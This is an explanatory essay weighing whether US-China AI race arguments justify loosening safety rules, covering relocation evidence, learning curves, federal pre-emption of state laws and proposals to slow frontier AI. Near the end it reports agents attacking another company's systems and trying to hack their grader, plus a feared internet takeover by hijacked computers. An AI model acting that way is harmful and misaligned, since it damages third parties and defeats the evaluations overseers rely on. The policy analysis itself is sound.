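# Whether supply chain race narratives justify loosening safety rules for AI

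## The claim and what it would have to show

A race narrative is an account of a technology as a contest between countries, usually the United States and China, that one side will win. In AI policy it often comes with a warning about safety rules, which are legal duties to prevent harm from a product or its making, such as testing, reporting or limits on use. The warning is that slow or strict regulation at home drives a technology abroad. People who make this argument point to solar panels, batteries and drones, industries that Chinese manufacturers now lead worldwide. When a reporter asked President Donald Trump in September 2026 whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation, he replied that he wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins", according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). David Sacks, formerly the White House's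 "AI czar", has also warned that the United States could lose to China if it adopts too many guardrails, as reported in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

The warning combines two losses that can happen separately. A country can lose a race to a faster foreign competitor even if nobody leaves. It can also lose factories while its companies keep the technical lead, as when a firm designs a product at home and pays a contractor overseas to build it. Whether either loss is a reason to loosen a safety rule depends on what moved, how it moved and what kind of rule was in force.

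### What "moved abroad" can mean

People say an industry moved abroad after any of three events. A firm may close a plant and reopen it in another country. It may keep the old plant and build the next one overseas. Or a foreign rival may outgrow the domestic firms, which shrink or fail without moving. "Relocation" can describe all three, as long as readers don't think only of the first.

Official counts of offshoring mostly track plants that close. Eurofound, the EU agency that studies living and working conditions, classes a case as offshoring when a company relocates or outsources an existing activity outside the country. Such a count leaves out plants that the company never built at home and the growth of competitors. Offshoring in this narrow sense has been fairly rare. It accounted for 7% of the European job losses that the agency tracked in 2003–2007 and less than 3% in 2015–2016, according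 to Eurofound's *Jobs recovery and role of offshoring*. For the United States in the years after the 2007–2009 recession, the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Through Layoffs and Offshore Outsourcing* reports that offshoring was uncommon in large layoffs, and that work that did relocate mostly stayed in the country and within the same company. These figures are old and do not isolate moves caused by regulation, but they suggest that factory relocation is a poor guide to how countries lose industries.

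Small drones are a case of the rival's growth. According to Noahpinion's *Why America fell behind in drones, and how to catch up again*, General Atomics and Northrop Grumman have dominated large military drones such as the Predator since the 1990s, and the United States lost its edge when drones turned into cheap commercial quadcopters. That loss did not require any Predator factory to move abroad.

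Repealing a rule could also affect the three events differently. It might keep a plant from closing or change where the next one is built. It would help against a foreign rival with lower costs and a larger home market only to the extent that the rule had raised domestic costs or held back domestic customers.

The claim must also specify which activity would move. Manufacturing is slow to move because it ties up a lot of money in one place. Testing and research can go abroad at short notice, since a team can fly its prototype to a country that permits the trial and bring the data home. Sale and use depend on where the customers are, and most customers don't move. A headquarters may be little more than an address. Vogel and Kagan (2002), in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, describe how American corporations can take their legal charter from any state and do business in all the others. States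 therefore relaxed their chartering rules to attract the fees. Delaware won that competition, and companies could be chartered there without moving any of their operations.

Statements about AI easily confuse one activity with another, such as running a headquarters with training models. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law article on the race narrative, cites two statements from Britain. In a survey by the startup network Tech Nation, 43% of UK founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters out of the country. OpenAI told the British government, in a consultation about copyright rather than safety rules, that companies choose where to train models partly by regulatory clarity and ease of compliance. That claim concerns compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. A founder could move a headquarters abroad and leave every engineer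 in London, and a company could train its models in Norway while its executives stayed in San Francisco.

### Which rules a move escapes

A production-site rule, such as a limit on sulphur dioxide from steel furnaces, binds whoever makes something in a given place. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, whom Vogel and Kagan quote, pointed out that nobody can tell steel from a dirty furnace apart from steel made with the most expensive emission controls. A steelmaker that moves across the border avoids the cost of the controls and can keep selling to the same customers.

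A market-access rule binds whoever sells in a given market, wherever the product comes from. For example, a carmaker that moves its assembly line from Germany to Morocco must still meet the EU's exhaust standards on every new car it sells in the EU, and can escape them only by giving up those buyers. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, attributes the EU's influence on foreign companies to the fact that capital can go elsewhere when regulation becomes cumbersome but consumers cannot. Leaving a market may cost a digital service more than an exporter of goods, according to the Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets*, because the exporter can send its goods to another country, whereas an online service often sells worldwide already and simply loses the revenue. Some AI law is also based on market access. The EU's AI Act covers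 providers in other countries when they intend their systems' output for use in the Union, partly to prevent circumvention, according to a recital quoted in *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025).

A use rule governs where, when or how anyone may operate a product. A speed limit, for example, applies equally to drivers of imported and domestic cars, wherever the carmaker chooses to build its factory.

Moving a plant therefore escapes only the rules that apply at the production site. The economists Maggi and Ossa (2020) draw much the same distinction in *Are Trade Agreements Good For You?* They found that when producers lobby over international agreements on domestic regulation, the agreements' welfare effects depend critically on whether they deal with product standards or production regulations.

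This distinction has exceptions. Some customers can move too. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) treats ordinary consumers as unlikely to leave the EU over AI rules, but allows that a hedge fund facing a more expensive financial product there might shift its assets out. A company can also run trials in a country with looser use rules, although it will still have to meet the stricter rule before it can sell at home. And a strict use rule can hurt domestic makers who never leave, by keeping their home market small while foreign rivals grow on sales elsewhere. Evidence that the rule contributed to such a loss would be in sales figures rather than plant closures.

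### The argument as a chain of premises

Written out in full, the argument for loosening a safety rule on these grounds needs four premises.

1. *Burden.* The rule slows firms or raises their costs.
2. *Relocation.* The burden is large enough to shift activity abroad.
3. *Durability.* The loss lasts.
4. *Net harm.* The loss is worse than the harm that the rule prevents.

The chain builds on Abiri, who identified three assumptions behind the case for deregulating AI in the name of national security. The "durable lead" assumption holds that a burst of unregulated speed can create a long-lasting lead over rivals. The "low drag" assumption, despite its name, holds that safety rules impose delays or costs large enough that removing them would bring a real gain in speed. The "net security benefit" assumption holds that reaching the frontier first adds more to a country's security than hasty, lightly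 governed deployment takes away. Abiri rejects all three, but the list is equally useful to someone who accepts them.

Abiri treats the flight of talent and capital as one of several mechanisms within low drag, alongside compliance costs and slow product launches. There are two good reasons to make relocation a separate premise. First, a firm under a heavy rule may slow down but stay, or leave without losing any speed. Second, durability means something different for relocation. Abiri asks whether an advantage gained by dropping rules would last, while the relocation argument concerns a loss caused by keeping them. The answers can differ, since rivals may match a new AI model within months, but an industry that has lost its suppliers and skilled workers may need decades to rebuild.

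Relocation also raises the problem of leakage, the share of a regulated activity that continues abroad after a country regulates it at home. If a rule closes ten plants and four reopen across the border, leakage is 40%. How much this weakens the case for the rule depends on the harm. If the harm is dust in workers' lungs, the country has protected its own workers, though others now breathe the dust. If the harm crosses borders, as with a gas that warms the climate or a dangerous AI model that anyone can download, the country may lose the industry and keep much of the harm. The relocation argument, where it holds, is therefore a more serious objection than an ordinary complaint about cost, because a rule with high leakage fails to prevent the harm it targets.

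Each premise can be false while the others are true. For example, a rule might require only tests that firms already run. The industry could still leave for cheaper electricity, with severe and lasting consequences, and repealing the rule would not bring any of it back.

Firms might also stay where they are even if the burden is heavy. According to Debora Spar and David Yoffie, whose work Vogel and Kagan summarise, mobile companies are most likely to drag standards down when their products or key inputs are much the same everywhere, the differences between countries are significant, and both sunk costs (money a firm has spent and cannot recover) and the costs of moving are minimal. These conditions rarely hold together, so in most industries firms have neither the capacity nor the incentive to shift their facilities freely. The studies available to Vogel and Kagan in 2002 likewise found that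 environmental rules had little effect on where firms located.

The loss of plants isn't durable if they leave and later return, for instance when energy prices or exchange rates change. A permanent loss isn't necessarily a net harm either, since a country that bans asbestos may lose its asbestos mills for good and be better off.

Because the argument needs every premise to be true, moderate confidence in each one justifies only low confidence in the whole. Someone who gives each of the four premises a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole argument about a 24% chance (0.7⁴). A defender can fairly reply that governments seldom wait for certainty, and that a modest chance of a permanent loss can outweigh a small benefit from a rule. But that reply depends on the size of the loss and the size of the benefit, so the defender needs to estimate both.

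### Testing the relocation premise

The history of other industries bears more directly on the relocation premise than on the other three, and that premise can be tested with fairly ordinary kinds of evidence.

The simplest test is timing. If a rule drove an industry out, the industry should have started to leave after the rule was first proposed, since firms can act on a proposal before a legislature votes on it. The relevant date is when firms made their investment decisions, which may be years before a plant opens or closes. If the industry was already shrinking before anyone suggested the rule, something else started the decline. Matching dates prove much less, because many other policies and market conditions change in the same year.

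Comparing countries with different rules helps to separate those changes. Suppose a country with a strict rule goes from 30% of world production to 10%, while a similar country without the rule goes from 30% to 12%. The first lost 20 points and the second lost 18, so the rule can account for roughly two points. The comparison country should not be the one the plants moved to, because the gap between the two countries would then count the same plants twice, once as a loss and once as a gain.

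The claim also has to account for the size of rival causes. Firms choose sites by wages, electricity prices, suppliers, subsidies and economies of scale (the fall in cost per unit as a plant or an industry makes more). A rule's cost has to be compared with these in the same unit, such as cents per watt of solar panel. Public arguments often skip this comparison. An opinion piece in Commercial UAV News blamed America's position in drones on a lack of "regulatory clarity and federal investment" without separating their effects, and unclear rules are a different complaint from too many rules. The Tech Nation evidence on British founders also mentioned shortages of specialist talent and of capital for growing companies. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warned the US government in 2025 that American developers might have to relocate overseas. As quoted by Abiri, that warning concerned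 a failure to address AI's energy requirements, so it is not evidence about safety rules.

Another test is to look at cases where subsidies change while safety rules stay the same. If plants return once a government starts paying for them, the rules alone were not keeping them out. This evidence is limited, because a generous subsidy can also cover the cost of compliance. Cases where a government repeals a rule but leaves its subsidies alone test the rule more directly. If no plants return, the rule was probably not the main reason they left, unless the suppliers and skilled workers had already gone and the loss had become hard to reverse.

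A firm's announcement that it may leave passes none of these tests. The firm has not moved, and companies that dislike a proposed rule have an incentive to threaten to leave. According to a commentary in Encompass, most technology firms that threaten to quit the EU or withhold new services there back down fairly quickly.

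## The case for loosening safety rules

The best-known advocates of lighter AI rules talk more about losing a lead than about companies leaving. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. President Trump responded the next day. According to ChinaTechNews' *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026), he acknowledged a need for some regulation but blamed the warnings on unidentified "negative forces" and said that winning the contest with China would itself help to address the risks. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, also wanted "some guardrails", provided that the country kept its edge. David Sacks replied to Amodei that company leaders could slow down on their own and agree not to build superintelligence. Trump and Johnson both accept some rules as long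 as the United States keeps its lead, which leaves open how much any particular rule would reduce that lead.

Vice President JD Vance (2025) made the economic case in *Remarks*, his speech to the AI Action Summit in Paris. He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He said American leadership was "no accident" because an open regulatory environment had encouraged companies to experiment and invest heavily in research. In Europe, by contrast, he said small firms faced such high legal costs under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, that some had blocked European users altogether. He also told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future (The Washington Times, 2025). *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised the speech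 as a vision of "permissionless innovation", the principle that people should be free to try new products without first asking a regulator.

Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, also compared the American economy with Europe's when he opened a hearing on AI in May 2025. His full statement is in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Video Sen. Ted Cruz presiding over hearing with Sam Altman* (2025). He said the two economies were almost the same size in the early 1990s, and that the American one is now more than 50% larger, almost entirely because of technology and shale oil and gas. He credited the light regulation of the early internet, including a moratorium on internet taxes that Congress enacted in 1998 so that state laws would not fragment online trade. Cruz said the moratorium was to last ten years, but the original act set three, and Congress later extended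 it several times.

The comparison supports him only in part. He attributes some of the gap to shale drilling, which had nothing to do with internet regulation. Europe and the United States also differ in many other ways that matter to young technology firms, such as access to venture capital and the number of languages they have to sell in. The 1998 moratorium stopped states from taxing internet access but did not lift any duty to prevent harm.

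### What the companies asked for

In March 2025, when the White House was collecting suggestions for its AI Action Plan, OpenAI (2025) listed "regulatory arbitrage" among China's strategic advantages. It meant that American states can enforce their AI laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, so American companies bear most of the burden. The phrase more often describes a company arranging its business to fall under the lightest rules.

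One serious argument for loosening safety rules is that market-access rules bind foreign sellers only where officials can enforce them. A state can order every developer that serves its residents to report accidents, but it has little hold over a company in Hangzhou whose model anyone can download. Strict rules could therefore shift use to foreign models even if no developer relocates.

It is unclear how heavy the burden is. OpenAI counted 781 AI-related bills that state legislators had already proposed that year, but most proposed bills never become law, so the count is a poor measure of the burden. The company asked for federal pre-emption, meaning a federal law that overrides state ones. Developers would voluntarily cooperate with the federal government on testing and security in return for exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI's example of such a rule was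 SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before release, and which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) made the same request and complained that AI policy had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" and had often ignored the harm misguided regulation can do. But it named a possible shortage of new energy supply as the core near-term constraint on building AI infrastructure. It also proposed that a developer's home government assess models with dangerous capabilities and that other governments accept the result, so that companies could test once and sell everywhere. Governments could adopt this proposal without making any test easier to pass.

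### The historical examples

These advocates mostly draw their historical examples from outside the solar panel, battery and drone industries. An essay from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, states that overly restrictive rules risk driving talent and investment elsewhere, possibly to rivals. Its historical example is nineteenth-century China, which resisted railways and factories for fear of social upheaval and within decades was outmatched by foreign powers. The example is a warning to countries that refuse to use a technology, but it has little bearing on whether manufacturers leave to escape a rule.

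According to DroneXL (2026), Brendan Schulman told an audience in Detroit in spring 2026 that the policy fight over robots resembles the fight over drones a decade earlier. Schulman led policy at DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market for small drones, before he joined the robot maker Boston Dynamics in 2021. Michael Perry, who ran DJI's North American business while it took over the American market, wrote about robotics that summer, after American regulators proposed to cut off imports of some foreign-made drones. In his account, Chinese robotics firms reached cheap mass production first, while American firms spent their money on software, safety systems and customer support. He argued that import restrictions give American firms time to close the price gap but do nothing else for them.

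Perry's argument supports the idea that a producer who reaches large volumes early is hard to catch up with, and the strongest case for loosening safety rules can start from that idea. But Perry was writing about import bans, which shelter domestic makers, so his argument does not show that safety rules harmed them.

### How an early delay could compound

People who make a lot of something learn to make it cheaply. Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, published the classic description in 1936: the labour that went into each aeroplane fell by about 20% every time a factory's cumulative output doubled. If the first unit costs c₁, then the cost of a unit after x units is

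c(x) = c₁ · x^(−b)

where b measures how fast the maker learns. A fall of 20% per doubling corresponds to a b of about 0.32.

Suppose, with invented figures, that two countries both learn at this rate and each doubles its cumulative output every year. One then adopts a rule that delays its industry by two years. By the end of the delay, the other country has produced four times as much in total, which is two extra doublings, so its costs are 0.8² = 64% of the delayed country's.

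If both industries keep doubling their output every year, the early starter's costs stay at 64% of the late starter's, so the delay alone does not widen the gap. The gap widens because customers tend to buy the cheaper product, which gives the early starter the orders it learns from. Suppose the early starter still doubles its output every year, but the late starter, short of orders, now needs two years. Four years later the early starter is four doublings ahead, its costs are 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of the late starter's, and repealing the rule would not bring the orders back.

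This happens in a real industry only if customers will switch for a lower price and the experience stays in the country that gained it. A late starter that can buy the leader's machines or hire its engineers begins partway down the curve. The rule must also have reduced output or sales, and a rule that adds a week of paperwork to a two-year project barely reduces either.

Where the conditions hold, one loss leads to others. Suppliers of parts set up near their largest customers, and engineers move to places where several employers want their skills. New firms then have a reason to open there too, because both are nearby. In a speech on American industry, Vance argued that a country that sends its industrial base abroad stops "making interesting new things right here at home". His example was shipbuilding. During the Second World War the United States built three Liberty ships (a type of cargo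 ship) every two days. It now builds about five commercial ships a year, while China builds more than the rest of the world combined. These figures show how far the industry has declined, but they don't establish the cause.

Skills are slow to rebuild for a related reason. Much of what keeps a factory running well is knowledge that its engineers have never written down. When the plant closes, they retire or change trades, and a country that wants the industry back may have to learn from the foreign firms that stayed in business. Supporters of looser rules can therefore accept that a given rule does little harm this year and still oppose it because of the harm they expect over decades.

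Frontier AI could work similarly. OpenAI told the White House that the cost of using a given level of AI capability falls about tenfold every 12 months, and that lower prices lead to much more use. At that rate, a developer three months behind its rival would charge about 1.8 times as much for the same capability (10^0.25). The rival's extra customers bring in revenue, which buys compute for its next model. As with aeroplanes, the gap widens only if customers stay with the leader and followers cannot copy it quickly.

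Regulators are badly placed to notice such losses. If an official approves a product that injures people, there are victims and probably an inquiry. If she delays a product that would have founded an industry, the firms never exist, and the people who would have worked for them do not know what they missed. An honest and competent official who answers only for the visible mistake will tend to be too cautious. (Accidents that a rule prevents are invisible in the same way, which pulls in the other direction.)

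Cruz's proposed SANDBOX Act would reveal some of these costs. Companies could ask regulators to waive or modify a rule. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Will AI’s Future be American?*, Congress would then receive regular reports on which outdated rules regulators had waived or modified most often, and could make the changes permanent. The reports would show which rules companies find inconvenient, but not which of those rules were also preventing harm.

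### The security version

Some advocates would loosen safety rules to make AI safer. They reason that the country with the leading AI models sets the standards in practice, because other countries build on those models and adopt the tests and norms that come with them. They expect a democracy to set better standards than a one-party state. In their view, a rule that made American models slightly safer but caused the United States to lose its lead could leave the world with less safe AI. This argument does not assume that the dangers of AI are small.

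In the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, Cruz says that the winning nation's values will be "reflected in AI", and that a Chinese victory would turn the technology into a tool for global surveillance and control. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote, in an essay opposing AI safety regulation, that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the race argument, quotes him and points out that many who share his view also seek government contracts, looser regulation or returns on their investments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent likewise called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026).

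OpenAI wrote that Chinese law requires DeepSeek, the developer of the R1 model, to hand over user data on demand, and that DeepSeek's models more readily produce instructions for crimes such as identity fraud. If customers abroad choose between an American model and a Chinese one, a rule that weakens the American model pushes some of them towards the one with fewer safeguards.

Countries are competing over AI standards. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered in China and without the United States, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). Less than seven weeks later, G20 ministers, including China's, issued a statement supporting "pro-innovation" policy, which the newspaper treats as the beginning of an American response.

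The security argument is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, notes that people downloaded Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, three billion times in six months. Amodei's plan would require inspections of new models, tests before release, and a way for owners to withdraw a model if something goes wrong. Nobody can withdraw a model that others have already copied, so the withdrawal requirement could end American open-weight releases while Qwen remained available, and the developing world would build on Chinese technology. Leavy's objection is strong against that requirement but much weaker against a duty to test models or report accidents, which open-weight developers can meet.

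### Attempts to override state AI laws

Congress has passed few rules for AI developers, so in the United States the argument has mainly been used to block or override state laws. Transformer reports that during the 2024 fight over SB 1047, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, with no federal safety standard in their place. The Daily BS (2025) quoted Senator Ted Cruz defending the idea in late June by comparing the moment to the dawn of the internet, when America's light-touch approach had been "critical and benefited America massively". Some Republican senators opposed the provision, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Because the provision included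 no federal standard, we can't infer from the vote how senators would have judged a single federal standard that replaced state laws.

Supporters soon tried again. In September, Cruz released a framework that could have pre-empted state rules, as Roll Call reported in *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025). By November, Republican lawmakers were circulating new language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). Trump also demanded one federal standard, writing in a post that without it "China will easily catch us in the AI race". He suggested adding the standard to the annual defence bill, Asianet Newsable reported, but Congress passed the bill without it.

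Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The order also withheld some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. OpenAI had similarly conceded in a footnote to its March submission that pre-emption would require an act of Congress.

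In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. Colorado had already replaced the 2024 act in May, after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it but before any court had ruled. The new version relies on notices to the public, and EPIC said it drops many important safety and testing requirements.

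Proposals in Congress have moved towards trading limits on state AI laws for audits of AI companies. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and have auditors examine OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

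Obernolte and Trahan also sponsor the FRONTIER Act, now the leading bill in the House. According to Broadband Breakfast, one clause would stop states from imposing new duties of risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting on AI developers. States could still regulate the businesses and people who use AI, and could still protect children. On 19 November Trahan called for floor pre-emption, a weaker form of override in which federal law would replace only state laws that protect people less. Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January 2027, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). The bill may therefore change from a limit on state rules to a minimum that states can exceed.

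## The cases for keeping safety rules

People who want to keep safety rules for AI make different arguments. Some deny that rules drive industries abroad. Others accept that certain rules can, but think most of the AI rules now in dispute would not. Dario Amodei accepts the rivalry with China and would still slow down. Another group thinks the people who describe the race largely created it. These positions conflict in places. For example, someone who believes the race is a fiction has no reason to limit safety measures to what the American lead allows.

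### Why Europe trails in technology

Vance and Cruz both cited Europe as a warning, but the legal scholar Anu Bradford explains its position differently. As Abiri summarises her 2024 article *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, she accepts that laws such as the GDPR impose real costs, especially on smaller firms. But she attributes most of Europe's gap with the United States to fragmented and shallow capital markets, punitive bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets. A software firm in Lyon that needs €50 million to expand would find fewer investors than one in San Francisco even if the EU repealed the GDPR.

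Bradford's list is a serious rival explanation, but it does not show that the rules had no effect. The causes can also combine, because a firm with little capital has less to spend on lawyers, so the same rule burdens it more.

Abiri goes further and argues that good rules can make firms faster. One of his better examples is drug approval in the United States. A 1992 law let the Food and Drug Administration charge drug companies fees to pay for reviews. The median review of a new drug took 26.6 months before the law and about 9.9 months in the decade after a further reform in 2012, while the number of approvals rose. Companies still had to show that their drugs were safe and effective. But the example also supports the other side, because it shows that a badly funded procedure had been delaying drugs by well over a year.

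Abiri also cites Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which lets selected firms test new financial products under its supervision. Firms that completed the tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. That comparison overstates the scheme's effect, because the regulator chooses which firms to admit and promising firms would have raised more money anyway. Another study he cites found a 15% increase in funding.

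Some of his other evidence is less relevant. He credits California's requirement that carmakers sell zero-emission vehicles with giving rise to Tesla, but that rule created demand for electric cars. Requiring developers to test AI models for dangerous abilities doesn't create demand for the models unless it makes people trust them more. The survey in which 57% of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main driver of growth was about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies.

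China is a closer comparison because its developers already work under rules that apply before release. Since 2023 the government has required security assessments for AI services that generate text or images for the public. According to Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose work Abiri cites, regulators held back Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot for roughly six months while they completed the assessment. Chinese models still caught up quickly over the same period, which shows that a rule can delay a product without deciding a race. But Beijing dropped a general licensing requirement before the rules took effect, and much of what remains concerns political content.

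This position is weakest when applied to the rules that legislatures actually write. Abiri concedes that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year. About 90% of small banks reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering some mortgages and lines of credit. He concludes that how a government regulates matters far more than whether it does. A lawmaker can accept all of this and still oppose a particular AI bill because she expects it to turn out like Dodd-Frank.

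### Which part of AI a rule touches

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), the blogger Scott Alexander accepts the race for the sake of argument and asks which rules could make America lose it. He divides AI into three layers: compute, models and applications. The United States is far ahead in compute, and because models depend mainly on compute, it leads in models too. He thinks China is most likely to win in applications, the uses people find for models in factories, schools, drones and so on, because it already leads in most advanced manufacturing.

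According to him, Chinese planners know this. They accept that their models will lag by a year or two and hope to make up for it by putting good-enough models to work sooner. An American model that is one generation better but only answers questions in a data centre may matter less than a Chinese model that runs factories.

Alexander then asks which layer of the supply chain each rule affects. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the two most discussed safety bills at the time, cover the largest developers. These companies would have to publish a safety policy, test whether their models can help with mass-casualty attacks, tell the government if they can, and not retaliate against whistleblowers. The duties fall on the model layer, where companies can afford them, and he estimates that they add about 1% to the cost of training a model. The Colorado AI Act of 2024, which the state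 has since replaced, would have applied to any institution that used AI to make decisions about people, such as a school, hospital or employer. Each would have had to assess its system for discrimination every year, notify the people affected and let them appeal. These requirements might have kept some small organisations from adopting AI at all.

He adds that some safety rules could lengthen the American lead. SB 53 requires developers to report how they protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Protection that stops a dangerous model from escaping also stops spies from stealing it. Location tags on chips would help officials catch smugglers. A modest rule now might also prevent an accident that would frighten governments into much harsher rules, as the attacks of 11 September 2001 did for aviation.

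Alexander accuses some opponents of safety rules, including David Sacks, of inconsistency because they also favour selling advanced chips to China. He argues that such sales would shrink the American lead far more than any safety bill under discussion would. This counts against people who hold both views, but it does not show that safety rules would shrink the lead only slightly.

Alexander's division by layers shows where a rule slows the country down, but it doesn't measure what the rule prevents. Someone who loses a job offer to faulty screening software is worse off whichever country leads in compute, and a rule on applications may be worth some lost ground. The division also rests on facts that can change. Zimmermann (2026) reports in *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was quickly catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI by July 2026,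 so the lead at the model layer looks less secure. Proposed rules have also become stricter. Alexander expected the next round to ask for outside audits and chip tracking, at a cost of perhaps another 1%. By November 2026 Amodei was asking for speed limits, which directly use up part of the lead. Alexander accepts that strong rules might matter once China solves its chip shortage, which he expects in the 2030s.

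### Harm at home

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who oversaw federal regulation under President Barack Obama, addresses the claim that the United States should not regulate AI until China does. In *AI Regulation and the China Question* (Sunstein, 2026), he starts with air pollution. If smoke from a power plant harms its neighbours, they can sue the owner for nuisance, and nobody would tell them to wait until China acts. The same reasoning applies to the Clean Air Act, the main federal air quality law, because Americans suffer the harm and benefit when it falls.

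Greenhouse gases are a harder case, because emissions in China also warm the United States. Sunstein argues that a country still benefits from cutting emissions alone, because doing so reduces warming a little and also cuts the ordinary pollutants that come out of the same chimneys and kill people nearby. He thinks it plausible that acting first encourages other countries to follow, though he admits that establishing this would take a lot of argument.

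Sunstein then compares much of AI law to the smoke example. Developers can already face lawsuits for libel, trespass or fraud, and few people would suspend those laws until China adopted similar ones. He favours a federal AI commission that would build on existing law, for instance to protect property and cybersecurity. It would aim to prevent harm inside the United States, so China's choices would be mostly irrelevant. They would still matter somewhat, because a fraudster in Ohio who loses access to an American model may download a Chinese one. Sunstein also acknowledges that safety rules can backfire, for example if a rule against AI cyberattacks held back the AI systems that defend against them.

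Matt Reardon, a reader, agreed in a comment under the essay that some regulations are worthwhile whatever rivals do, but said the current dispute is over rules strong enough to make people feel secure against catastrophe. Such rules would restrict the most capable models themselves, which have both civilian and military uses. Many people also believe that the first country past some threshold of capability will win everything, and that racing to reach it carries a small chance of disaster for everyone. Nobody can weigh those possibilities the way regulators weigh the harm from one more tonne of sulphur dioxide.

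Reardon is right about the most ambitious proposals, but rules on dangerous capabilities can also prevent harm at home. Amodei describes one example in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Without being asked, a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) attacked the systems of another American company, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. They also tried to hack the program grading them. The danger came from the agents' capabilities. A rule on how developers contain such agents would protect American firms even if no Chinese developer followed it.

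### Slowing down within the lead

In the essay, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei gave the attack as one of two reasons for slowing frontier AI development. The other, he wrote, was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents no better behaved than OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

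Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about how dangerous AI behaves. Now he thinks that researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take in order:

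1. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. They would check that the company kept its safety commitments and would report incidents, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for competitors.
2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.
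3. The United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

Amodei treats the rivalry with China as real, and wrote that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party. Shultz (2026) quotes the passage critically in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. Amodei also asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. These restrictions would support a slowdown, because a longer lead leaves more room for one. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic in the Senate, had already called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant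 controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), followed on 30 November. It outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and slower frontier development. Amodei still calls a complete stop infeasible and undesirable. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed, and that complying with it should not shield a company from lawsuits. OpenAI had asked in 2025 for an exemption from state rules on frontier models, so OpenAI and Anthropic have differed on who should regulate those models.

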